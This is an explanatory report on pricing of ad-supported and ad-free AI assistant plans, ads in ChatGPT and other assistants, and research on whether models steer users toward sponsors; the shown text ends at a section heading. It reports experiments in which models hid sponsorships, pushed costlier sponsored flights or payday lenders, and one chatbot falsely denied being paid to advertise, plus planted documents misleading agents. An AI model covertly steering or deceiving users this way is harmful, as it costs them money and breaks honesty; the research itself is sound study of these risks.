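# Can the pricing of ad-free and ad-supported AI answers be aligned with user welfare?

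## What are ad-supported and ad-free AI answers, and how are they priced?

Providers, the companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, pay for the computing behind every answer. They recover that cost partly from subscribers and partly from advertisers. An ad-supported plan is free or cheap, and its answers may come with ads. Users get an ad-free plan by paying for it or by accepting a lower usage limit. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has offered both kinds of plan since February 2026.

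Suppose someone in the United States asks ChatGPT for help choosing a mattress, an example from Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026). On the ordinary Free plan, an ad for a bedding shop may appear under the reply because of what she asked. She pays nothing and can send as many everyday text messages as she likes. OpenAI lifted the cap on text chats for its Free and Go plans in August 2026 but kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools.

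A user who finds the ads annoying can turn them off without paying. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a setting that removes ads from the Free plan in return for fewer messages a day and the loss of some tools, such as image generation and deep research (a mode that compiles long reports). When she reaches the lower limit, a banner may offer her the choice to upgrade or turn the ads back on.

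She could also pay $8 a month for Go, which gives her more images, uploads and data analysis but may still show her ads. PPC Land (2026) reported that price in January, and the price tracker CostBench still listed it on 10 October in *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* reported in February that Go users, like Free users, could accept fewer messages to avoid ads, but the current help page offers that option only on the Free plan. Plus has no ads and costs $20 a month, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*. Pro is also ad-free and costs $100, $200 or $500 a month. These tiers differ mainly in how much use they include, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

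A ChatGPT user can pay a fee, see ads or accept a lower usage limit, and the Go plan comes with both a fee and ads. Moving from Go to Plus removes the ads for another $12 a month, but the $12 also buys higher limits and access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not included in Go according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*. Because OpenAI doesn't sell ad removal separately, its plan prices don't show how much an ad-free answer costs.

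### Why a free answer costs money

A language model generates each answer from scratch, one word or part of a word at a time, and each step requires a very large calculation on expensive chips. Long answers therefore cost more than short ones, and the millionth question of the day costs nearly as much as the first. A newspaper, by contrast, can write an article once and distribute copies for almost nothing. The cost of serving someone on a free plan grows with use, and somebody else has to cover it. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it is advertising because keeping the Free and Go plans fast and reliable requires costly infrastructure.

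DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *ChatGPT Shows Ads* that OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of computing power in 2025, at an estimated cost of more than $9 billion, against revenue of $20 billion. These company-wide totals include work for paying customers, so free answers cost less than the full computing bill, but the figures don't show how much less.

Ads brought in far less than that in their first months. In August 2026, OpenAI reported ad revenue running at $1 billion a year and more than 1 billion weekly users, or about a dollar per user per year. This average is crude, since the billion includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries that ads had not reached. Still, a Go subscriber pays $96 a year and a Plus subscriber $240, so one extra Plus subscriber was worth as much to OpenAI, before costs, as the ads shown to a couple of hundred average users. This gives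 OpenAI a reason to consider how its free plan affects sales of its paid plans, as well as how much the ads earn.

### From a US test to 89 countries

OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and began testing them on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. In late March it said that pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand would follow. In May it opened Ads Manager, a tool that lets small businesses buy ads without going through a salesperson. On 11 August it added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Ads were available in over 40 countries by the end of that month. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the total had reached 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

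ChatGPT's first ads showed a company's name, logo and link in a section marked as sponsored, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). On 5 October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format, with a US test planned for later that month. In this format, users see several images from one advertiser while ChatGPT generates a picture they have asked for. The ads disappear once the picture is ready.

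OpenAI's advertising revenue rose quickly. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* reports that OpenAI claimed an annualised rate of $100 million in March, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the rate at $1 billion on 31 August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December OpenAI's chief financial officer gave figures of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. An annualised rate scales a recent stretch of revenue up to twelve months, so one measured just after the busiest online shopping day of the season probably overstates a full year's revenue. Advertising remains a small part of OpenAI's business, as the company expects about $35 billion in revenue from all sources in 2026. Axios (2026) cites a projection by the advertising group WPP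 Media that ads in generative AI will reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030.

OpenAI sells ad space by auction, and advertisers can bid per thousand showings or per click. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes this as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In such an auction, the system scores each ad on its bid and its relevance to the conversation. The ad with the highest score wins, and the advertiser pays roughly the lowest bid that would still have won. In February, OpenAI said it would put the ad most relevant to the chat first. Its help page now lists both relevance and advertisers' bids as what determines the order. By August, most campaigns used per-click bidding or bidding tuned to outcomes such as a purchase, so most advertisers are trying to get users to act on an ad rather than just see it.

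### What the other providers do

Qiu and Mei went through the official documentation of the main assistants in May 2026. The table gives the position at that date.

| Service | Paid ads with answers? | What the provider documents |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Yes | Search and shopping ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining their link to the conversation |
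| Meta AI | None disclosed | Shopping help; chats may shape the ads a person sees across Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | No | Product cards and direct purchase; advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No | A pledge to stay free of ads and of paid product placement |

Unlike OpenAI, Google gives readers no choice of plan. It puts ads into AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, by default for all users. The ads were still rare more than a year after launch. PPC Land reports that they launched in October 2024 on phones in the United States, and that the marketing firm Adthena checked 25,000 searches in November 2025 and found ads in AI Overviews in 0.052% of them, or about 13. Perplexity began selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, but the head of its advertising business left after nine months.

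A conversation with an AI assistant can contain no ads and still earn advertising money. Meta, for example, can use what users say to its assistant to help choose the ads in their feeds.

### Beside the answer, inside it, or out of sight

The mattress buyer's ad appears below the reply in a separate, labeled box. She can ignore it, and OpenAI promises that the reply is the same one she would have got without the ad.

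A provider could instead write the ad into the reply. For example, ChatGPT would recommend a medium-firm mattress and then name a brand, in the same voice and paragraph, because the brand had paid. The provider might or might not label this as an ad.

Or the reply could contain no ad that anyone could point to. It might name several brands, all of them reasonable, but describe the sponsor's more warmly, put it first, or leave out a cheaper rival. This is steering: changing an answer's content, ranking or wording to favour a paying party. Qiu and Mei offer a definition of commercial influence that covers all of these cases:

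P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation and π the commercial intervention. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends the product, or the user selects it, with the intervention, and the second is the same probability without it. The difference is the influence. A user can see the intervention in a labelled box and discount it, but when the intervention steers the reply, she can't tell what the reply would have been without it.

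The only ads documented in live products appear beside the answer. Qiu and Mei found that the major deployments all label ads and keep them separate from the reply, and they knew of no working system that openly auctions space inside generated text. Researchers have designed several such auctions, some of which sell influence over the reply word by word, but these remain proposals. Two live formats come close to putting ads in the answer. Google places some ads within the AI summary's area of the page, and Copilot adds a line connecting the ad to what the user has been talking about. OpenAI wrote in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users, but didn't say what that would involve.

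Documentation is good evidence about visible ads but weak evidence about steering, because a provider that quietly steered answers would be unlikely to disclose it, and no user could detect it from one reply. Sellers can also steer answers without the provider's consent, and an ad-free subscription does not prevent this. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which sellers shifted the choices of AI shopping agents by rewriting their own product descriptions.

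### Menus, surplus and welfare

Economists study price lists like ChatGPT's using mechanism design, which starts with a desired result and looks for rules that would produce it when people act in their own interest and know things the rule-maker doesn't. OpenAI can't observe how much each person values an ad-free answer, so it offers a menu of plans, and people sort themselves by choosing one. Each plan has a price, a quality of service and an ad load, which is the amount of advertising its users see.

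In a hypothetical example that ignores computing costs, a provider has two users, a lawyer and a student. Ad-free answers are worth $25 a month to the lawyer and $6 to the student. Answers with a light ad load are worth $18 to her and $5 to him. The ad-supported plan is free, and the student's views bring in $2 a month. The provider can charge at most $7 a month for the ad-free plan, because at $8 the lawyer would come out $17 ahead, compared with $18 on the free plan. A menu of plans is incentive compatible when each person does best by choosing the plan meant for them, and here that requirement caps the price. Economists call the surplus that the lawyer keeps because she could switch plans an information rent. In auctions, incentive compatible means that each bidder does best by bidding what the ad is worth to them.

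At a price of $7, the lawyer is $18 better off and the student is $5 better off. Consumer surplus, the value people place on a service minus what they pay for it, is $23, and the provider takes in $9.

Now the provider raises the ad load until the free plan is worth only $10 to the lawyer and $3 to the student. Ad revenue edges up to $3. The lawyer will now pay as much as $15 to get away from the ads, so the provider's takings double to $18 while consumer surplus drops to $13. (A rival could spoil this by offering her something better, and the example leaves rivals out.)

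Whether society has gained depends on whose gains and losses we count. Users and the provider together had $32 before and have $31 now. If the extra ads also leave advertisers $2 better off, the total for all three groups has risen by $1. Economists call any such total "social welfare", and papers on AI advertising differ on whose gains they include. We may therefore learn nothing about users' welfare from a proof that some arrangement "maximises welfare".

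### When choices and clicks mislead

Consumer surplus also has a weakness. Economists usually infer what a thing is worth to people from their choices, which works for bread because anyone who dislikes a loaf can buy a different one next time. But people ask an assistant questions because they don't know the answers, so they may not notice a bad reply. The mattress buyer can discount an ad she sees, but if a steered reply leaves out a cheaper mattress, she may sleep on the more expensive one for ten years without finding out. If the reply cost her $200, she might have been better off not asking, yet she would still choose the free plan tomorrow and might well give the reply a good rating.

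User welfare means what the answers are actually worth to people, minus what they pay and the harm from the ads. The surplus inferred from people's choices equals this welfare only to the extent that they can judge what they are getting.

Clicks don't reliably show whether ads benefit users, either. According to PPC Land, Microsoft, which sells the ads in Copilot, reported in August 2025 that they drew click-through rates 73% higher than traditional search ads and conversion rates 16% higher. The ads may have matched what people wanted more closely, in which case users gained too. Qiu and Mei accept that someone short of time can benefit when a system brings up a relevant product. But the same figures could also result from people being less cautious in a conversation with something that has just helped them.

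A profit-seeking provider picks the menu that maximises its income from subscriptions and ads, less the cost of computing. The best menu for users is the one with the highest user welfare among those that cover the provider's costs, which rules out giving everyone unlimited ad-free answers at no charge. The question is when these two menus are the same. The example of the lawyer and the student shows that they can differ even when both users know exactly what each plan is worth to them. If users can't tell a good answer from a steered one, the provider has less reason to move its menu closer to the one that is best for them.

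## What do ads do to users' trust and decisions?

Ads can annoy the mattress buyer or lead her to a worse purchase. They can make her distrust a good answer and ignore advice that would have saved her money. They can also make her hold back personal details, such as her bad back or her budget, so that the assistant gives her a more generic reply. But an ad can also help her by showing her a mattress that suits her better than any she would have found herself.

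Researchers have surveyed people about annoyance and privacy and run experiments on trust and choice, but there is very little evidence on whether ads led anyone to end up with a worse product.

### What users say about ads

Fortune (2026) reported in February on a survey by Outward Intelligence in which 41% of US adults called AI ads intrusive. Another 33% said it depended on how the ads were personalised.

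People who already use assistants seem fairly tolerant of ads. The market-research company Zappi surveyed 1,000 of them in the United States in May 2026. Its report, *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, found that 60% of those on free plans would keep using a free version with ads, 17% would pay for an ad-free version and 17% would switch to another assistant. Half of all respondents said they would probably look further into a product after seeing a relevant ad. Their most common worry was too many ads (42%), followed by answers becoming biased toward advertisers (33%).

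Zappi also found that 52% would change how they use memory and personalisation, which let an assistant draw on what it knows about a user. That figure overstates how many would withhold information, because it includes 25% who would leave memory on and only opt out of ad targeting, which needn't make their answers worse. The other 27% said they would become less willing to use personalisation at all. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) gives the example of a business user who wants help with a workflow but leaves out the company's internal procedures for fear that the chat will feed an ad system. Zappi's respondents were predicting their own behaviour, though, and people often do less to protect their privacy than they say they will.

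### Ads written into the answer

Surveys can only cover ads that people know about, but *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested ads that users might miss. The experiment, first described in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), used a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Both models predate 2025 and current ones write far better, so the results may understate how well an assistant can now blend an ad into a reply.

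The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States, kept 179, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each person spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter. Some used a chatbot without ads. For others, the chatbot built a profile of the user, and the system picked a product to fit the topic and worked it into the reply. A third set got the same kind of ads, plus a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply that contained an ad. The researchers tested all three versions on two models, which made six groups of about 30 people.

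Products came up about eight times per conversation. In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed Marvel appeared in a story because it was relevant. Others mistook the advertisers' links for sources. GPT-4o with unlabelled ads got the highest ratings of the six versions for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance, ahead of GPT-4o without ads.

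The ads hadn't improved the answers. Tang and colleagues ran the smaller GPT-4o-mini through six standard tests with fixed right answers, with and without the ad instructions. With the instructions, it scored about the same on four tests and two to three percentage points lower on the other two, which covered coding and general knowledge. When GPT-4o graded the quality of conversations in a further test, the version with ads scored lower in every category. So a provider that judges its ads by user ratings could conclude that they improve the product. However, the groups of 30 were too small to measure the gain in ratings precisely, and the chatbot advertised at every opportunity, which a commercial service might not do.

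In the ad groups, 34 participants still found the ads inconvenient during writing tasks. One was drafting a teacher's cover letter, and the chatbot added a passage about using Canva, a design tool, to make classroom materials. An employer would have read the passage as the applicant's own words.

The label made people more wary. Participants rated GPT-4o lower on every measure when its ads were labeled with the link, although they still found it more helpful and credible than the version without ads. Of about 60 people who had the link on their screens, 29 didn't notice it and only four clicked it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads instead. One asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise. The chatbot said no, and the participant later complained that it had lied.

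### What people choose

Tang's participants didn't have to choose a product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) came closer to a real purchase in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles with an average price of $7.40. They randomly made a fifth of the displayed books "sponsored". Sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest on average, so someone immune to the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

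| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

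A participant's detection score was the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference by itself (4.4 points, which could be chance), but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. The effect was similar across five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and criticized the others. They attached caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and described them briefly and flatly. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats. The researchers didn't vary the caveats, so this is only a correlation. It is still worrying, because a shopper who reads that a rival mattress tends to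 sag has no reason to think she is looking at an ad.

After choosing, each participant could swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion produced real conviction. It probably did, but conviction is a poor measure of whether the choice was good, because nobody had read the book yet. Most participants also preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so they can't have cared much which book they got.

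The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. Among people who had used the search engine, the share keeping their book barely changed. In each of the three groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, it dropped by about five percentage points. Since only about a third had kept their books at first, roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The drop was as large among people who had seen the labels all along. Some may have decided that the book was wrong for them, and others may just have resented the manipulation.

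This experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can influence people's choices, but only weak evidence of how much this harms them. No participant spent their own money, and a disappointing novel is a small loss. Steering someone to the wrong mattress or loan could do much more harm, but measuring it would require a study that follows buyers after the sale.

### From a feed to advice

More reassuringly, a long experiment on Facebook by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in how much users who saw ads and users who didn't valued the service. People may complain about ads but lose very little from them, or the benefits of useful ads may make up for the harm from irritating ones.

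This result probably carries over fairly well to ads in a labelled box below an answer, the format ChatGPT uses, because readers can skip the box much as they would scroll past an ad in a feed. Salvi's experiment also supports this comparison, since the chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally changed few choices.

The result doesn't apply well to ads that change the answer. In a feed, a photo of a friend's baby is just as enjoyable whether or not you trust the ad underneath, but an answer is only useful if the reader can rely on it. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) describes a "fake friend dilemma", in which a conversational agent exploits a user's trust to serve some other goal.

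Like consumer surplus, the measure also misses bad purchases that people never find out about. If Brynjolfsson's team had run the same comparison on Tang's GPT-4o chatbot, the people who saw unlabelled ads might well have valued the chatbot more than the people who saw none.

A provider can also lose users' trust without altering any answers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* described rampant speculation among users that they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's replies, when OpenAI had announced its ad test but not yet begun it. Subscribers can become suspicious too. Ji and colleagues point to a controversy in December 2025, when some paying ChatGPT users saw app suggestions that looked like ads. Advertising can harm subscribers who see no ads if it leads them to doubt sound recommendations.

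One provider's conduct may damage trust in the others. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants took advice from an agent with a hidden incentive to manipulate them. Those who could see its tactics exposed as they chatted rated their trust in its intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 for those who could not. By the end, when all participants had learned of the incentive, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups.

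Ji and colleagues use the term "effective quality" for the part of an assistant's capability that still helps the user after accounting for the effects of ads. Steering lowers effective quality by making replies worse. It also falls when users distrust the assistant or withhold details from it, even if the model is just as capable and the provider has kept every promise.

### Why a provider might want a faint label

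Labelling an ad can reduce users' trust in the assistant as well as in the ad. According to Ji and colleagues, *When AI advertises* (Haofei Qin, Mingfeng Lin and Han Zhang, March 2026) found that an ad disclosure lowered users' trust in the AI by making it seem less neutral, even when they had explicitly asked for the advertised product. Ji and colleagues don't say how large the effect was.

A label also changes where people want the ad. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 258 conversations, each with a fixed answer and a matching ad, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Human raters compared these versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" marker, for a total of 18,576 judgments. They answered six questions, including which version read more smoothly, which made the ad easier to notice, which felt less manipulative and which they preferred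 overall.

The researchers scored each position by how often raters preferred it to the others. Raters tended to prefer positions that made the ad less visible, and adding the label shifted their preference toward the end of the reply. These preferences were stable: random halves of the data gave nearly the same scores. But every version contained an ad, so the comparison can't show how much people would have preferred a reply without one. The raters also knew they were judging ads, and an ordinary user might not notice an ad that the raters found smooth.

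A provider thus has a reason to make ad labels easy to miss while technically complying with a labelling rule. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, note that native ads, which imitate the articles around them, work better when readers don't realise they are ads, so some publishers use fine print or low-contrast labels. Many countries require disclosure without requiring it to be prominent. Half the participants missed Tang's blue link, even though it was an honest attempt at a familiar design.

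Salvi's results complicate this argument. A warning and clear labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. If that held for real sales, a provider would lose little ad income by labelling clearly. The greater risk would be that users thought less of the assistant and stopped using it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar pattern with chatbots that flatter their users. Explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust, and made people slightly less likely to say they would return. But the warnings had limited effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice, so they gave users little protection.

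Blunter warnings may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were harder to persuade when they knew the chatbot was trying to change their minds. Before the chat, they had to spend at least ten seconds on a page that explained how the chatbot would try to persuade them, and during the chat they saw repeated banner reminders that it had instructions to change their opinion. These participants were discussing their opinions rather than shopping, which may explain some of the difference from Salvi's result. A company that sells ads is also unlikely to show such a banner voluntarily.

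### Is it right to trust paid advice less?

One could argue that none of this lost trust harms users, because people should be wary of advice that an advertiser has paid for, and a label that makes them wary is working as intended.

Users are right to be wary of steered answers, and Salvi's participants weren't wary enough. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so participants who saw the label should have disregarded the sales talk. If they had, about 20% would have chosen a sponsored book, but more than 55% still did.

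Distrusting every answer shown with an ad hurts users when the ad hasn't influenced the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 in 100 mattress buyers choose well on their own, 80 do if they follow an honest assistant's recommendation, and 50 do if they follow a steered one. Buyers should follow only the honest assistant, but both show a "Sponsored" box, so buyers can't tell which they are using. If the box leads them all to ignore the advice, 10 more buyers in every 100 choose well where the answer was steered, and 20 fewer do where it was honest. Blanket distrust therefore helps buyers on average only if more than two thirds of the answers with ads are steered.

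How much users should trust a reply therefore depends on whether it would have been the same without the ad. An ordinary label identifies only the paid box or sentence, so users have to guess whether the ad changed the rest. Sponsorship could sometimes be a good sign, if the companies willing to pay most are the ones whose products suit the user best. Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsors at random, which ruled out that possibility in their experiment.

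### What users can and can't feel

Users notice right away when ads annoy them, and can weigh that annoyance against the price of an ad-free plan. They also notice when an ad leads them to something they like. But the mattress buyer, who knows she didn't mention her bad back, never sees the better answer she would have got if she had. And if she ignores a sound recommendation because she is suspicious of it, she won't find out how much it would have helped her.

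Of the ways ads can harm users, a worse purchase is the hardest to notice. When Salvi's chatbots openly promoted sponsored books, only 22% of participants reported any bias, and when the chatbots were instructed to hide the promotion, 15% did. A user who buys a disappointing mattress on a chatbot's recommendation will probably blame the manufacturer. So when users say how much ads bother them, or choose between a free plan and a paid one, they are mostly responding to the annoyance of ads and the occasional useful find.

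## Do AI models favour sponsors when told to?

The chatbots in Salvi's experiment pushed sponsored books because the researchers had instructed them to persuade. A company that runs an assistant could do the same with a sentence in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message and that users don't normally see.

Payment can also shape an answer less directly. During training, a developer could reward the model for replies that favour a sponsor, which would leave no instruction to find. Sellers can reword the web pages that an assistant retrieves. Assistants also call outside tools, such as a shop's product search, whose results may include paid listings.

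AI models may also favour a company without anyone intending it. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes a class that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a "council" of models from five companies. Claude Code always made Claude the chairman, though nobody had asked it to. This is only an anecdote.

Qiu and Mei argue that the remedy depends on who is behind the influence. They propose disclosure for paid influence, antitrust enforcement when a provider favours its own products, and better security against manipulation by outsiders.

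Researchers have mostly studied commercial influence through instructions, because anyone with access to a model can write a system prompt. Their experiments show how models respond, but not that any provider has steered answers this way in a live product.

### A flight to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model chose between two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $699. The researchers picked the airlines at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

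The system prompt included an instruction to "prioritize displaying" flights from three sponsoring airlines, which is much weaker than an instruction to recommend them. Two other wordings produced similar results. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship | Advertised a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
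|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

In a second task, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight by name, but models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time, and GPT-5.1 did in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the setting. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the flight's price 21% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast also described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 95% of cases, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

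In the other two tasks, the system prompt asked the model to promote sponsors when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". In one, the user wanted help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model tried to solve the problem, but many added an advertisement for a service the user no longer needed. In the other, the user had a financial problem, such as being unable to pay for a brother's insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Of the ten models in this test, only Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders.

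Claude's result suggests that a model can take harm to the user into account before following a hint about sponsors. But when Claude mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never said the flight was sponsored, so a model that protects users' money may still not disclose sponsorships.

### Richer customers, dearer flights

On average, models recommended the sponsored flight in 64.1% of trials with well-off customers and 48.6% of trials with poorer ones. The gap was 2 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 62 for DeepSeek-R1. The averages are more reliable than the figures for single models, some of which conflict. For Gemini 3 Pro, Wu and colleagues report rates of 74% and 27%, a gap of 47 points, but elsewhere they give the gap as 57 points.

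The customers also differed in more than wealth. A neurosurgeon might be flying to a concert, while a warehouse worker had to deal with a family emergency. To isolate money, the researchers told the models how much the customer had and what commission the website would earn, then fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ

Here cₛ is the sponsored fare, cₙ the cheaper fare, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. α measures the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β the weight it gives to the extra cost relative to the customer's wealth, and γ the weight it gives to the website's commission. If the sponsored flight costs $800 more, (cₙ − cₛ)/w is −0.2 for a customer with $4,000 and −0.004 for one with $200,000. A model with a positive β will therefore recommend the sponsored flight less often to the poorer customer.

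Most models leaned towards the sponsor and took some account of the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. They don't seem to have been maximising the website's profit. Mentioning sponsors was enough to tilt their advice, even when the website earned only 1% of the fare. Paying an extra $800 hurts a neurosurgeon less than a poorer customer, but she is still $800 worse off if the flights are otherwise equal.

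Some models recommended flights that customers couldn't afford. When a customer had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When the customer could afford neither, the figure was 31.5%.

### Were the models just following instructions?

The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the models did what their operator asked, which is usually good. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that the experiment is no evidence that ChatGPT or its rivals steer real users.

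The blog is right about real users. It is also partly right about price, since a customer may be happy to pay more for a favourite airline. But paying twice as much on average is hard to justify when the sponsors are random and the schedules are similar.

Obedience to instructions explains less about why models recommend sponsored options than it seems to. Wu and colleagues also added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that wanted to protect its customers with such an instruction would have to test it on its own model.

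### How well did the result hold up?

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which had been in the original study, and on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models did so in 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer customers.

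The team's first attempt had gone badly wrong. Like Wu's team, they used a language model as a judge to classify the replies, and they made three mistakes that the original paper's description didn't rule out:

- They limited the judge to 64 tokens (word fragments) of output. A judge that reasons before answering used them all up and returned nothing, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of about 65%.
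- Some models returned their answers in a different data field from the one the program read. The program stored blank replies and never judged them.
- The judge could see the models' private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. It counted this as telling the customer, and the rate of undisclosed sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

Even after these repairs, the results depended on which model judged the replies. For the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. The finding that many models favour sponsors still holds, but small differences between models in either study mean little.

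Maier and colleagues also report that their α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, closely matches the original 0.86, but the two numbers are probably on different scales. Their 0.81 is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%, while Wu's 0.86 appears to be a probability already. The underlying pattern does hold up. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. Most of that jump came between $500 and $5,000, when the customer became able to afford the sponsored flight.

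### Influence without a sales instruction

Wu's models are about a year old, but a newer one can also favour sponsors. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, as a shopping agent in a simulated store. The agent bought the best product every time when the store had no sponsored slots, but only 63.3% of the time after the store added labelled ones near the top of the search results. When the researchers moved an inferior product into one of these slots, the agent went from never buying it to buying it in 48 of 60 trials.

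An option's position in a list may matter more than whether it is sponsored. *PriceBench* (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, and five of the models picked the first hotel listed almost regardless of price or quality. More capable models responded more reliably to price and quality.

AI agents tend to be less likely to choose options labelled "Sponsored", according to research reviewed in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026). But *Ads for Agents* reports that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) found a weaker effect when the system prompt described the agent as working for a booking platform. A company may therefore be able to make its assistant treat sponsors more favourably just by telling it whom it works for.

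An assistant can also steer a user before it recommends anything. It might ask the mattress buyer how soon she needs delivery, because the sponsor delivers quickly, and never ask about her back. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with 40 simulated shopping cases. The sponsored product was the best one in 40% of cases. A model chose it in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after questions designed to favour the sponsor. The questions favouring the sponsor led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none. Because the shoppers were simulated, the size of the effect on real ones could be quite different.

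*The Illusion of Choice* describes a test that combined two influences on an AI assistant. Researchers planted misleading documents for it to retrieve and instructed it to reframe what it found. The share of correct decisions fell by up to 50 percentage points among people who relied on the assistant, and by up to 28 points among AI agents acting for people.

### Ads inside tool results

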